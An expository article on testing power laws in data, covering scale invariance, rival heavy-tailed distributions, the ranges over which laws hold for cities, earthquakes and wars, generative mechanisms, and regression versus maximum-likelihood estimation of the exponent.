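# Power laws in data: how to test for them and over what range they hold

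## What a power law claims

In a power law, one quantity changes as a fixed power of another. If the power is −2, doubling the second quantity cuts the first to a quarter, whether the second goes from 1 to 2 or from 1,000 to 2,000. Scientists use the term for two claims that need different kinds of evidence. One is about how two quantities relate, and the other is about how often different values of a single quantity occur.

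Newton's law of gravity is a power-law relationship. The force between two bodies is inversely proportional to the square of their distance, and a physicist can check this by measuring the force at several distances. Neural scaling laws are relationships too. They are fitted curves that relate an AI model's performance to its size, its training data and the computation used to train it. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was proportional to its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) raised to the power −0.076. Doubling the parameters therefore multiplied the loss by about 0.95, provided that data and training time were not limiting the model. A curve like this may describe a pattern without explaining its cause, as Zhao (2026) observes of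 scaling laws generally in *From Approximation to Emergence*.

A power-law distribution concerns many observed values of one quantity, such as the populations of American cities. In *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, Newman counted how many of the roughly 2,700 cities with at least 10,000 people fell into each size range. Plotted on logarithmic axes, the counts formed nearly a straight line. The power-law claim is that the frequency of a size falls as a fixed power of the size. Newman credits the observation to Auerbach, though many people attribute it to Zipf.

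A power law that relates two measured quantities has to be tested differently from one that describes how a single quantity is distributed. A researcher who plots loss against model size has a separate measurement of loss for every point, and can choose both the slope and the height of the fitted line. In a plot of city sizes, the vertical coordinate is a count of the same data, and the counts become small and noisy for the largest cities. The probabilities must also add up to one, so the slope and the size at which the power law starts together fix the height of the line. Tests built for distributions rely on these properties and need changes before they can be applied to a fitted curve.

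### The density and the survival function

Many everyday quantities, such as human height, have a typical size. The tallest man on record stood 272 cm and the shortest 57 cm, a ratio of 4.8. For the populations of American cities and towns, Newman puts the ratio of largest to smallest at 150,000 or more, so an average describes them badly. *Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) reports that the mean population of a city, town or village in the 2000 census was 8,226, while a significant fraction of the population lived in places larger by several orders of magnitude.

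For a quantity x that can take any value from some lower cutoff x_min upwards, the power-law distribution has the density

p(x) = ((α − 1) / x_min) · (x / x_min)^(−α)

The density p(x) times a narrow width is the probability that an observation falls in an interval of that width at x. The exponent α (alpha) sets how fast the density falls as x grows. The factor in front only makes the total probability equal one.

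The definition of a power law includes a lower cutoff because x^(−α) grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero. The exponent must also be greater than 1, or the area under the curve above the cutoff would be infinite. A power-law claim covers only the tail, which is the observations at or above the cutoff. For counts, such as the number of times a word occurs in a novel, Clauset and colleagues use a version restricted to whole numbers, with the same x^(−α) and a different constant in front.

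Adding up the density from x to infinity gives the survival function, the probability that a value in the tail is at least x:

P(x) = (x / x_min)^(−(α − 1))

With an exponent of 2.5, about 3% of tail values (10^(−1.5)) are at least ten times the cutoff. One in a thousand are at least a hundred times the cutoff, and about 3 in 100,000 are at least a thousand times the cutoff.

Researchers often prefer to plot the survival function because it shows every observation without requiring a choice of bin width. The survival function falls with exponent α − 1, while the density falls with exponent α, so an exponent of 1.5 from a survival plot and one of 2.5 from a density may describe the same data. The names can also be confusing. Newman treats "Zipf's law" and "Pareto distribution" as synonyms for a power-law distribution, the difference being mainly which variable Zipf and Pareto put on which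 axis.

### Scale invariance and the straight line

In the example with an exponent of 2.5, every tenfold step up in size removes about 97% of the values that remain. The step from 10 to 100 times the cutoff removes the same proportion as the step from 100 to 1,000. This property is scale invariance: the curve keeps its shape whatever unit or magnification an observer chooses. Newman illustrates it with computer files. If files of 2 kB are a quarter as common as files of 1 kB, then under a power law files of 2 MB are also a quarter as common as files of 1 MB. (An exponent of 2 produces that quarter.)

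Among distributions, only the power law has this property, and the proof is short. Suppose that multiplying x by any factor b changes the density only by a constant that depends on b, so that p(bx) = g(b) · p(x). Setting x = 1 gives g(b) = p(b)/p(1). Put that back into the first equation, differentiate with respect to b, and set b = 1. What remains is

x · p′(x) = (p′(1) / p(1)) · p(x)

and every solution of this equation is a constant times a fixed power of x.

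Scale invariance also explains why a power law is a straight line on logarithmic axes. Equal distances on a logarithmic axis represent equal multiplications, so if each doubling of x reduces the frequency by the same proportion, the line drops by the same distance each time. Taking logarithms of the density gives log p(x) = −α log x + constant, a line of slope −α. The survival function gives a shallower line of slope −(α − 1). A power-law relationship between two quantities also gives a straight line. For example, the loss that Kaplan and colleagues fitted has slope −0.076 when plotted against the number of parameters.

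A true power law must look straight on log-log axes, apart from sampling noise. But a straight line is only weak evidence of a power law, because lots of distributions give "straight-ish" lines. Shalizi (2007) makes this point in *So You Think You Have a Power Law*, a blog post announcing the work with Clauset and Newman.

### What the exponent does to averages

The exponent α determines whether a power-law distribution has a finite mean and variance. When α is greater than 2, the mean is x_min · (α − 1)/(α − 2), which is three times the cutoff x_min when α is 2.5. The mean grows without limit as α falls towards 2, and it is infinite when α is 2 or below. The variance depends on the average of the squared values and is infinite when α is 3 or below. Clauset and colleagues remark that the exponent usually lies between 2 and 3, so a typical claimed power law has a finite mean but an infinite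 variance.

Any finite sample has a finite average, but Newman explains that when a distribution's mean is infinite, the sample average does not settle down. Most samples give a modest average, but occasionally one contains a value so large that it far outweighs the rest. The largest of n observations grows roughly as n^(1/(α − 1)). When the exponent α is 2.5, collecting a thousand times as many observations makes the expected maximum about a hundred times larger. At 1.8, the value Newman estimated for the intensity of wars, the maximum grows faster than the number of observations, so the average keeps growing as more data are collected.

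That case also shows that the formula can assign probability to impossible values. Newman measured intensity as battle deaths per 10,000 people in the warring countries, which cannot exceed 10,000. The power law therefore has to stop somewhere, and the mean intensity of real wars is finite, whatever the fitted exponent implies.

Small changes in the exponent α have large effects on the share of the total that comes from the largest observations. For α above 2, the top fraction F of observations in the tail accounts for a share F^((α − 2)/(α − 1)) of the sum of all values in the tail. The top 1% account for about 22% of that sum when α is 2.5 and about 66% when it is 2.1, so an error of 0.4 in the exponent could change the estimated share by a factor of three.

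### The rival distributions

A tail is heavy if it decays more slowly than any exponential curve. Power laws have heavy tails, and so do several other distributions that a researcher could mistake for one. These are the usual candidates, with Greek letters standing for constants that the researcher fits to the data:

| Distribution | Density in the tail, up to a constant | Shape on logarithmic axes | Heavy tail? |
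|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | exp(−λx) | Bends down more and more steeply | No |
| Lognormal | (1/x) · exp(−(ln x − μ)² / (2σ²)) | Parabola, nearly straight over short stretches if σ is large | Yes |
| Stretched exponential | x^(β − 1) · exp(−λx^β) | Bends down, slowly if β is small | Yes, if β is below 1 |
| Power law with exponential cutoff | x^(−α) · exp(−λx) | Nearly straight at first, then drops away | No |

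Alstott, Bullmore and Plenz (2013), in their paper on the *powerlaw* software package, call the exponential the minimum alternative to test a power law against. If a power law doesn't fit better than an exponential, there is little reason to think the tail is heavy. The two distributions differ greatly when the data extend far enough above the cutoff. For example, if a power law with exponent 2.5 and an exponential have the same share of values, about 3%, above ten times the cutoff, then above a hundred times the cutoff the power law has one value in a thousand and the exponential has about one in 30 million billion.

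The lognormal is much harder to tell apart from a power law. A quantity is lognormal when its logarithm follows the bell curve, which happens when many independent positive factors multiply, as when a town grows or shrinks by a random percentage each year. On logarithmic axes its density is a parabola, and the bend can be very slight. With σ = 2, one of the settings Clauset and colleagues used in their simulations, the slope steepens by only about 0.6 for each tenfold rise in x. The bend is easy to miss when the data span only one or two factors of ten and the counts at the far end are noisy.

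In a power law with an exponential cutoff, the cutoff is at the upper end of the range, where the curve starts to fall below the power law. The lower cutoff, x_min, is where the power law begins. Shalizi interprets an exponential cutoff as a sign that the quantity has a characteristic scale, because very large events occur at power-law rates up to some size and become exponentially rare beyond it. Setting the decay rate λ to zero gives the pure power law.

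### Likelihood, p-values and the three-step recipe

Likelihood measures how probable the observed data are under a given model with given parameter values. Suppose a tail contains two observations, at 2 and 10 times the lower cutoff. With x measured in units of the cutoff, the product of the two densities is 0.0025 for an exponent of 2 and about 0.0013 for an exponent of 2.5, so the likelihood is about twice as high for the smaller exponent. Maximum likelihood estimation selects the exponent with the highest likelihood among all possible values. A likelihood ratio compares two models, such as a power law and a lognormal, on the same observations.

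A p-value is the probability, if a specified model were true, of getting a summary of the data at least as extreme as the one observed. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), which sets out the American Statistical Association's position, stresses that a p-value is not the probability that the model is true. In experimental papers, researchers usually hope for a small p-value because it counts against an uninteresting explanation. But when the model being tested is the power law, a small p-value counts against the power law, and a large one means only that the test found no clear conflict between the power law and the data.

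Clauset, Shalizi and Newman combined these ideas into a procedure that has become the standard reference point. Clauset began the project in late 2004, and the paper circulated from June 2007. It appeared in print in the journal *SIAM Review* in 2009, as Clauset (2009), in *Power laws and all that jazz, redux*, reported with some relief. Its authors wanted to replace the habit of drawing a line through a logarithmic plot, which Shalizi traces back to Pareto in the 1890s, with something that could return the answer "no". Many of the pieces already existed, and they describe their own contribution as bringing them together. In outline:

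1. Fit the power law, estimating both the exponent α and the lower cutoff x_min from the data.
2. Test the fit by measuring how far the data lie from the fitted law and asking how often samples from a true power law would lie further away. A p-value above 0.1 leaves the power law plausible. Otherwise, reject it.
3. Compare the power law with its rivals through likelihood ratios. If a ratio differs significantly from a tie, its sign tells the researcher which distribution the data favor.

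"Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data" argues that even when data pass its test, a researcher can rarely, if ever, be certain that a quantity follows a power law. The most anyone can say is that the observations are consistent with one and perhaps inconsistent with some competing distributions. The paper also notes that few empirical phenomena follow a power law for all values of x. More often the law applies only above some minimum, so the paper's method begins by estimating this lower cutoff along with the exponent.

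## Why a power law rarely holds for every value

### The low end

A power law without a lower cutoff would put more and more observations at smaller and smaller sizes. For city sizes, this quickly becomes absurd. Newman fitted a power law to US cities of 40,000 people or more and got an exponent of 2.30. He recalls that Milliken, Oregon, had a population of four when he passed through in 1993. If the fitted law held down to places of that size, the country would have about 160,000 towns for every city above 40,000.

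Some quantities have no values below the cutoff. A word that appears in a novel appears at least once, and Newman's fit to the word counts in *Moby-Dick* starts at one. Other quantities, such as income, follow a different distribution there. Mitzenmacher, in *A Brief History of Generative Models for Power Law and Lognormal Distributions*, reports that the economists Aitchison and Brown found that a lognormal fit lower incomes better and a power law fit higher ones better.

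In other cases the cutoff comes from the way people collected the data. Corral and Serra (2019), in *Time window to constrain the corner value of the global seismic-moment distribution*, attribute the lower limit of the earthquake power law to catalogues that miss small earthquakes. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, studied 565 conflicts over two thousand years and left out any with 3,000 casualties or fewer, partly because nobody could find all the small wars of the fifth century. Newman's fit to book sales starts at two million copies because the list he used contained only books that had sold at least that many. When a cutoff comes from how a list was compiled, the power law might extend well below it.

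### The high end

The average of a power-law quantity is the sum, over all sizes, of each size times its probability. If the sizes are divided into tenfold ranges, such as 1 to 10 and 10 to 100, each range has sizes 10 times as large as the one before and a probability 10^(−(α − 1)) times as large, where α is the exponent, so its contribution to the average is 10^(2 − α) times as large. When α is 2.5, each range adds about a third as much as the one before, and the sum converges. When α is 2, every range adds the same amount, and when α is below 2, each range adds more than the last. The mean is therefore infinite when α is 2 or less, so a quantity with a limited total cannot follow such a law at arbitrarily large sizes.

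Earthquakes are the standard example. Seismic moment, the physical measure of an earthquake's size, is the stiffness of the crust multiplied by the area of the rupture and the distance the rock slipped. Each unit of magnitude corresponds to about 32 times as much seismic moment but, according to the Gutenberg-Richter law, about a tenth as many earthquakes, so each unit contributes about 3.2 times as much total moment as the one below it. In terms of seismic moment, the law is a power law with an exponent of about 1.67. Corral and Serra put the exponent at 1.6 to 1.7 and conclude that the law is unphysical if it covers the whole range of sizes. The usual reason, given in *Rigorous statistical detection and characterization of a deviation from the Gutenberg-Richter distribution*, is that the Earth would have to release infinite energy.

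That reason is not quite right, because any finite period contains a finite number of earthquakes and therefore a finite total, whatever the theoretical mean, as Sornette and Sornette point out in *General theory of the modified Gutenberg-Richter law for large seismic moments*. An infinite mean implies instead that the total grows faster than time. With the earthquake exponent, it typically grows as time to the power 1.5, so doubling the period multiplies the total by about 2.8. Such growth conflicts with physics only if the total, or the rate at which the Earth supplies it, has a limit. Sornette and Sornette regard a limit as plausible for earthquakes but call it a hypothesis. For money or people on a given date, the limit is much easier to establish because someone could in principle count the total.

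Data that follow a power law with an exponent above 2 also have an upper limit, but it affects the average less. Newman's city law predicts that about one in 100,000 cities with more than 40,000 people would be larger than the whole US population of 300 million. Ruling those cities out lowers the theoretical average by about 7%. With an exponent of 1.8, Newman's estimate for wars, the average depends heavily on where the limit lies.

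Cirillo and Taleb found a way to use such a limit. The tail of their war data was so heavy that the mean looked infinite, but a war can't kill more people than are alive, which was 7.2 billion in 2015. They rescaled the casualties with a formula that hardly changes values far below 7.2 billion and stretches values near it towards infinity. They then fitted an unbounded heavy tail to the rescaled data and converted the result back. The mean came out finite and at least 1.5 times the average of the recorded conflicts. They had to take the limit from outside the data because no recorded conflict killed more than 19% of the world's population, and bounded and unbounded tails look almost identical that far below the limit.

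It is therefore hard to find where a tail bends, even when everyone agrees that it must. Sornette and Sornette assumed a fixed average rate of moment release and derived a power law multiplied by an exponential taper. Compared with the pure power law, earthquakes beyond the taper's characteristic size are about ten times less likely, and those beyond seven times that size are about ten thousand times less likely. Corral and Serra tried to locate the bend with a global catalogue of 7,585 earthquakes above magnitude 5.75, recorded between 1977 and mid-2012. For one version of the taper, the data were consistent with a bend anywhere from magnitude 8.6 to 10.2, a factor of about 250 in seismic moment. They also considered a law that stops abruptly at a maximum magnitude. If that maximum were 9.5, seismologists would need about 14,000 earthquakes to estimate it to within a window of 0.4 magnitude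 units, and would have to wait until about 2042 to record that many. Halving the window would take until about 2147.

### Laws that hold only in the limit

Some distributions approach a power law gradually and never reach it. The simplest is the shifted power law,

p(x) ∝ (x + k)^(−α)

where k is a positive constant. Aschwanden and Scholkmann (2025), in *Power Laws Associated with Self-Organized Criticality*, describe fits that add such a constant to imitate the gradual flattening that appears when a survey misses many small events. When x is much larger than k, the shift hardly matters. When x is much smaller than k, the density is nearly flat.

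The local slope on logarithmic axes shows how fast the approach is. Taking logarithms gives log p(x) = −α log(x + k) + constant, and differentiating with respect to log x gives a downward slope of

α · x / (x + k)

At x = k the slope is half of α, and at x = 9k it is 90% of α. The table gives the cost in data of waiting for the slope to settle, for a quantity that starts at zero and has a limiting exponent of 2.5:

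| Point on the curve | Local slope as a share of α | Local slope | Observations above this point |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = k | 50% | 1.25 | 35% |
| x = 9k | 90% | 2.25 | 3.2% |
| x = 99k | 99% | 2.475 | 0.1% |

Of 10,000 observations, about 316 would be above 9k and about 10 above 99k. A fit that starts low has plenty of data but gives the wrong exponent. Raising the starting point brings the exponent close to the right value but leaves very little data to estimate it from.

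Statisticians cover such cases with a general definition called regular variation. A distribution is regularly varying if its survival function is a power of x multiplied by a slowly varying function. A function ℓ(x) is slowly varying if ℓ(tx)/ℓ(x) approaches 1 as x grows, for any fixed positive multiplier t. The logarithm is slowly varying. Doubling x from 10 raises log x by 30%, but doubling x from a million raises it by only 5%. The shifted power law is regularly varying, since its survival function is x^(−(α − 1)) times a factor that approaches a constant.

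Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2018), in *Scale-Free Networks Well Done*, define a power law this way and reserve "pure power law" for the case in which the extra factor is constant. They note that a regularly varying distribution can have any shape below an arbitrarily large threshold. The definition fixes the exponent in the limit but not how large values must be before the limit is a good approximation, and network scientists disagree about whether that is acceptable. A lognormal fails even this loose definition, because its slope on a log-log plot steepens without limit.

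Restricting values to whole numbers causes a smaller departure of the same kind. *The distinct flavors of Zipf's law* (Corral, Serra and Ferrer-i-Cancho, 2019) compares two forms of Zipf's law for words. One relates a word's count to its rank, and the other gives the share of words that have each count. A pure power law in one form is only approximately a power law in the other, though many researchers treat the two as equivalent. If a word's count is inversely proportional to its rank, the share of words that occur n times is proportional to 1/(n(n + 1)), while the matching pure power law is 1/n². The true share is half of what the pure law gives at n = 1 and 90% of it at n = 9.

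### What the mechanisms predict

Researchers often support a power-law claim by pointing to a process that would produce one. Few of these processes produce a power law for every value, and researchers can also use them to predict where the law should start and stop.

Preferential attachment is a rich-get-richer process. In the version that Mitzenmacher describes, web pages appear one at a time and each new page links to one existing page. With some fixed probability it links to a page chosen at random, and otherwise it links to a page with probability proportional to the number of links that page already has. If the fixed probability is one half, the exact solution of the equations gives the fraction of pages with j incoming links as 4/((j + 1)(j + 2)(j + 3)). For large j this falls as j^(−3). For small j it behaves almost exactly like a shifted power law with k = 2, so the slope reaches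 90% of its limit at about 18 links.

Citations need a larger shift. New papers start with no citations, so the model must give them a constant initial attractiveness, or nobody would cite them. Newman finds that an average of 8.6 citations per paper and an exponent of 3 require a constant of about 8.6. The resulting distribution is close to a shifted power law with k = 9.6, whose slope reaches 90% of its limit at about 86 citations. Newman's own fit to real citation counts begins at 100. This agreement is encouraging but modest evidence for the model, since Newman set the constant to reproduce the exponent. The power law also has an upper end in real data. Newman's derivation lets the number of papers grow without limit, but in a real collection no paper can have more citations than there are papers to cite it.

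In multiplicative growth, a quantity changes by a random percentage at each step. Mitzenmacher gives an example based on Champernowne's model of incomes. In each period a person's income halves with probability 2/3 or doubles with probability 1/3, except that people in the lowest bracket, which starts at a minimum income m, stay there instead of halving. Over time the lowest bracket comes to hold half the people, the next a quarter and the one after that an eighth. The probability of an income of at least x is then m/x at the edges of the brackets, a power law with exponent 2 that starts at the minimum.

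If the minimum is removed and nothing else changes, income is a product of many independent random factors, so it becomes lognormal. It also keeps shrinking. After 100 periods, a typical income would have halved a net 33 times, to about a ten-billionth of its starting value. *Stochastic equations and cities* (2023) describes the same change in Gabaix's model of city growth when the barrier that stops cities from becoming too small is removed. *Modulated Branching Processes, Origins of Power Laws and Queueing Duality* (2007) shows that a power law also results if cities or companies disappear when they reach the barrier, instead of being pushed back up.

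Sornette and Cont, in *Convergent multiplicative processes repelled from zero*, give the exact conditions. The average logarithm of the growth factor must be negative, so that the quantity drifts downwards, and something must keep it from getting too small. If the drift is upwards, the quantity moves away from the floor and its distribution is lognormal again. The exponent α is 1 + μ, where μ is the positive number for which the growth factor raised to the power μ averages 1. In the income example, μ = 1 because 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 2 = 1, which gives the exponent of 2 found above.

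Even with a floor, the power law takes time to spread to larger values. Sornette and Cont estimate that after t steps it extends to about e^√(Dt) times the floor, where D is the variance of the log growth factor, and that the tail above that point is roughly lognormal. *Dynamical approach to Zipf's law* (2019) also includes an upper cutoff while the process is still settling. A young system could therefore follow a power law only between the floor and a lognormal tail.

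Multiplicative growth gives a lognormal distribution when every member of the population has been growing for the same length of time. Mitzenmacher shows that if ages instead follow an exponential distribution, the same growth produces a power-law tail, even without a floor. The full distribution has two straight segments on logarithmic axes, one for small values and one for large. Variants of this model have a lognormal middle and a power-law tail, which may account for the mixed shape of income data.

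A critical point is a setting at which a system loses its typical scale. Newman's example is a large grid in which each square is coloured independently with the same probability. When the probability is low, the coloured squares form small clusters with a typical size, and when it is high, one cluster spans the grid. At a probability of about 0.5927, the cluster sizes follow a power law. The derivation redraws the grid with larger squares, which leaves big clusters roughly unchanged but wipes out small ones, so it covers only the tail. The power law also requires a precise setting, which Newman thinks real systems are unlikely to hit by coincidence.

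Some systems may reach the critical setting on their own, which is called self-organized criticality. In a simple forest-fire model, trees grow at random on a grid and lightning burns whole clusters, which keeps the density of trees close to the critical value. The exponent for fire sizes is about 1.19, so the mean fire size would be infinite on an infinite grid. Newman simulated a grid of 5,000 by 5,000 squares, where no fire can burn more than 25 million squares, and the curve visibly drops away from the power law as it approaches that limit. Physicists call this a finite-size effect. Wildfires on US federal land show a similar drop, although Newman stresses that nobody considers the model an accurate picture of a forest.

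### What a claim has to state

To be checkable, a power-law claim must specify the quantity, the range and the precision. The choice of quantity matters because the same events can follow different laws when measured in different units. For example, earthquake magnitudes have an exponential distribution, but the seismic moments of the same earthquakes follow a power law. A claim about words should specify whether it is about ranks or counts.

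Anyone reporting a power law should give both ends of its range, or say that the data do not reach the upper end. The width of the range also matters. Aschwanden and Scholkmann compiled 64 published and new fits and found exponents scattered from about 1.5 to 4.3 when the range covered less than three factors of ten. Over wider ranges the exponents clustered at 1.99, with a standard deviation of 0.30. They infer that the real uncertainty of an exponent is about 15%, compared with the 1% that papers typically report. That probably overstates the fitting error, because the fits mix different phenomena, and there is no strong reason why wars and web links should share an exponent. Their comparison for solar flares is cleaner because it covers one phenomenon. Data from three instruments and five fitting methods gave an exponent of 1.790 with a standard deviation of 0.058, or about 3%. Newman's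 quoted error for flares was 0.02, which covers sampling error but not the choice of cutoff.

A precise claim also specifies how closely the data have to follow the law. For example, it is true that the slope of a shifted power law is within 10% of its limit from 9k upwards, but false that the slope is constant from k upwards. Corral and Serra's earthquake results can be stated this way too, as a power law in worldwide seismic moment with an exponent of 1.6 to 1.7, from magnitude 5.75 up to a bend somewhere between 8.6 and 10.2.

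## Estimating the exponent

The methods below take the lower cutoff as given, which leaves the exponent α as the only unknown in the power-law density. The traditional method is to plot the data on logarithmic axes, fit a straight line and read the exponent off its slope. The main alternative is maximum likelihood, which estimates the exponent directly from the observations.

To compare the two approaches, Clauset and colleagues generated 10,000 whole numbers and 10,000 continuous values from power laws with an exponent of 2.5 and a cutoff of 1, then estimated the exponent of each set in six ways. The figure after each ± sign is the method's own estimate of its error.

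| Method | Whole numbers | Continuous values |
|---|---|---|
| Line through a histogram, equal bins | 1.5 ± 0.1 | 1.39 ± 0.05 |
| Line through a histogram, bins of growing width | 1.5 ± 0.1 | 1.19 ± 0.02 |
| Line through the survival function, equal bins | 2.37 ± 0.02 | 2.480 ± 0.004 |
| Line through the survival function, no bins | 2.570 ± 0.006 | 2.4869 ± 0.0003 |
| Maximum likelihood, continuous formula | 4.46 ± 0.03 | 2.50 ± 0.02 |
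| Maximum likelihood, whole-number formula | 2.49 ± 0.02 | 2.19 ± 0.01 |

The histogram estimates are too low by 1.0 to 1.3, and their reported errors don't reflect this. Maximum likelihood recovers the exponent if its formula matches the type of data, but is far off otherwise.

### Lines through histograms

One way to estimate the exponent is to bin the data, plot the logarithm of the counts against the logarithm of the bin positions, fit a line by least squares, and read the exponent from its slope. The estimate can be wrong even with a large sample. Newman applied this method to a million random numbers drawn from a power law with an exponent of 2.5 and got 2.26 ± 0.02.

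The count in a histogram bin varies from sample to sample by roughly the square root of its expected value. That is 1% of the expected count for a bin that should hold 10,000 observations and 50% for a bin that should hold 4. Equal distances on a logarithmic axis represent equal proportional changes, so the points scatter more towards the tail. Least squares assumes equal scatter everywhere, so it gives a nearly empty bin in the tail as much weight as a bin with thousands of observations.

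The noise is also lopsided. If a bin should hold 4 observations, a count of 7 raises the logarithm by 0.56, while a count of 1 lowers it by 1.39. The usual formula for the error of a fitted slope assumes Gaussian noise, so it doesn't apply.

When a line is fitted to a log-log histogram, empty bins drop out of the fit because zero has no logarithm. Corral and Deluca (2013), in *Fitting and goodness-of-fit test of non-truncated and truncated power-law distributions*, identify this as an important source of bias. Among 10,000 whole numbers drawn from a power law with an exponent of 2.5, for example, the expected count of the value 100 is about 0.07. In most samples the value never appears. When it does, its count is at least 1, more than 13 times too high. The far end of the histogram consists of values that happened to appear, and their inflated counts make the fitted slope shallower.

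Widening each successive bin towards the tail by a fixed factor puts more observations in each bin, but published tests disagree on how much this helps. Three tests each used 10,000 whole numbers drawn from a power law with an exponent of 2.5. Goldstein, Morris and Yen, in *Problems with Fitting to the Power-Law Distribution*, got an average estimate of 1.78 over 50 runs. Bauke (2007), in *Parameter estimation for power-law distributions by maximum likelihood methods*, got 2.40 over 500 runs, could not reproduce the larger bias, and suspected that it came from the details of the binning. Clauset and colleagues got 1.5. A method this sensitive to how the researcher draws the bins is hard to trust on real data, where the true exponent is unknown.

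DeWitt and Garrett (2024), in an article on cloud sizes reprinted in DeWitt's *Weather and Climate Without Fluid Mechanics* (2026), argue that fitting a line to a log-log histogram gives an accurate exponent if the researcher first discards every bin with fewer than about 24 observations. They tested the rule on artificial data with an exponent of 2 between 10 and 1,000, using samples of 1,000 to 10,000 observations and 30 to 300 bins, with 200 samples for each combination. With the rule, the 95% interval around the estimate missed the true exponent less than 5% of the time, as it should. The rule works because the logarithm of a count is close to Gaussian once the count is above about 24.

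Discarding the largest observations removes the bias but also loses some precision. Goldstein and colleagues found this when they fitted a line to only the five smallest values, which contain most of the data. The average estimate was exactly 2.50, but the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.045, against 0.017 for maximum likelihood on the same samples. The line fit would have needed about seven times as much data to match that precision.

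### Lines through the survival function

Each point of the survival function uses every observation at or above that value, so the curve is much less noisy than a histogram. The table shows the benefit, especially for continuous data. But the line through the unbinned points gave an exponent of 2.4869 with a reported error of 0.0003, and the estimate differs from the true value by more than 40 times that error.

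The reported error is far too small because least squares treats the points on the curve as independent, although neighbouring points share nearly all their observations. A few extra very large values in a sample, for example, raise the curve at every smaller value. Bauke's repeated runs give a better idea of the real uncertainty: line fits to the survival function averaged 2.395 with a standard deviation of 0.304, about 19 times the 0.016 for maximum likelihood.

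The fitted line also may not describe a possible distribution. The survival function has to equal 1 at the cutoff, but ordinary least squares can put the line above or below 1 there. If the quantity has an upper limit, the survival function bends down near that limit even when the density is an exact power law, so a straight line is the wrong shape to fit.

Ten invented values show several of these faults at once. Suppose the cutoff is 10 and the observations are

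11, 12, 14, 17, 20, 26, 35, 55, 110, 400

The survival function is 1 at 11, 0.9 at 12 and so on down to 0.1 at 400. A least-squares line through the ten points on logarithmic axes has a slope of −0.64, so the estimated exponent is 1.64. The standard formula gives an error of 0.02. At the cutoff, the line gives a probability of 0.97 instead of 1. An error of 0.02 would be remarkably small for ten observations, and maximum likelihood gives a very different figure below.

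The line has an r² of 0.99, meaning that it accounts for 99% of the vertical variation. A high r² is weak evidence for a power law, though researchers often cite it. A survival function can only go down, and a falling line will account for much of the variation in almost any falling curve. The whole numbers from 11 to 20 look nothing like a power law, yet they give an r² of 0.86. Clauset and colleagues conclude that a low r² would count against a power law, but that in practice r² is rarely low, whatever the true distribution.

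Some of this can be fixed. Forbes (2023), in *Linear Regression for Power Law Distribution Fitting*, forced the regression line through a probability of 1 at the cutoff. The slope was still too shallow on average, by about 4% with 100 observations, but this error shrinks toward zero as the sample grows. After Forbes corrected for the error, regression came closer to the true exponent than maximum likelihood in about 42% of simulated samples. Forbes still recommends maximum likelihood.

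### The maximum-likelihood estimate

For n observations, the likelihood is a product of n densities. Its logarithm is easier to work with and peaks at the same exponent:

ln L(α) = n ln(α − 1) − n ln x_min − α Σ ln(x_i / x_min)

The sum runs over all the observations in the tail. The first term rises with α and the last one falls, so there is a single peak. At the peak the derivative with respect to α is zero:

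n / (α − 1) − Σ ln(x_i / x_min) = 0

Solving for α gives the estimate:

α̂ = 1 + n / Σ ln(x_i / x_min)

The hat marks a value estimated from data. In a true power law, ln(x/x_min) follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/(α − 1). The formula averages this logarithm, which measures how far each observation lies above the cutoff, and converts the average into an exponent. Muniruzzaman derived it in 1957, and many statisticians know it as the Hill estimator, after Hill's 1975 paper.

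The error comes from how sharply the log-likelihood peaks. If it falls away steeply on both sides, only a narrow range of exponents fits the data nearly as well as the best one. The second derivative measures the steepness, and here it is −n/(α − 1)². The standard error is one over the square root of its size:

σ = (α − 1) / √n

For an exponent of 2.5 and 10,000 observations, this gives a standard error of 0.015, close to the 0.016 that Bauke found by simulation. In large samples, no unbiased method can have a smaller standard error.

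For the ten invented values, the logarithms ln(11/10), ln(12/10) and so on up to ln(400/10) sum to 11.84. The estimate is 1 + 10/11.84, or 1.84, with a standard error of 0.84/√10, or 0.27, which is 13 times the standard error from the fitted line. The range within one standard error of the estimate is about 1.58 to 2.11, so the mean could be finite (if the exponent is above 2) or infinite.

The estimate uses the logarithms of the values, so a single very large value doesn't dominate it. If the largest value were 4,000 instead of 400, the sample mean would rise from 70 to 430, but the estimated exponent would fall only from 1.84 to 1.71.

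With few observations the formula runs slightly high. The average estimate is (nα − 1)/(n − 1), so for ten observations and a true exponent of 2.5 it would be 2.67. Replacing n by n − 1 in the numerator removes the bias and brings the example down to 1.76. The standard error is also too small in this case, because the exact formula for small samples,

σ = n(α − 1) / ((n − 1)√(n − 2))

gives 0.33 instead of 0.27. Clauset and colleagues suggest at least 50 observations as a rule of thumb, by which point the bias is about 1%. The random error is much larger than that, about 0.21 for an exponent of 2.5, and cutting it to 0.1 would take 225 observations.

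All of this assumes that the power law has no upper limit. If it stops at a known maximum, the exponent that maximizes the likelihood has no closed-form formula and must be found numerically. DeWitt counts this extra complexity as a reason to prefer fitting a line, but it seems a minor one, since Corral and Deluca find the exponent with a standard optimization routine.

### Whole numbers

For counts such as citations or links, the log-likelihood becomes

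ln L(α) = −n ln ζ(α, x_min) − α Σ ln x_i

where ζ(α, x_min), the Hurwitz zeta function, is the sum of k^(−α) over every whole number k from x_min upwards. No simple formula gives the best α, so again a computer finds the peak.

There is a shortcut, which is to use the continuous formula with x_min − ½ in place of x_min:

α̂ ≈ 1 + n / Σ ln(x_i / (x_min − ½))

The shortcut treats each whole number as a continuous value rounded to the nearest integer. An observation of 10 could then have been anything from 9.5 to 10.5, so the continuous law has to start at 9.5. If the ten invented values are counts, the shortcut lowers the estimate from 1.84 to 1.81.

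Clauset and colleagues found the shortcut accurate to about 1% or better when the cutoff is at least about 6. The unmodified continuous formula needs a cutoff of about 100 to be as accurate. At a cutoff of 1 it is badly wrong, which is why it gives the 4.46 in the table. About three quarters of whole numbers drawn from a power law with an exponent of 2.5 equal 1, and each of them adds ln(1/1) = 0 to the sum. The logarithms therefore average 0.29 instead of the 0.67 expected for continuous values, and the smaller average produces a larger estimate of the exponent.

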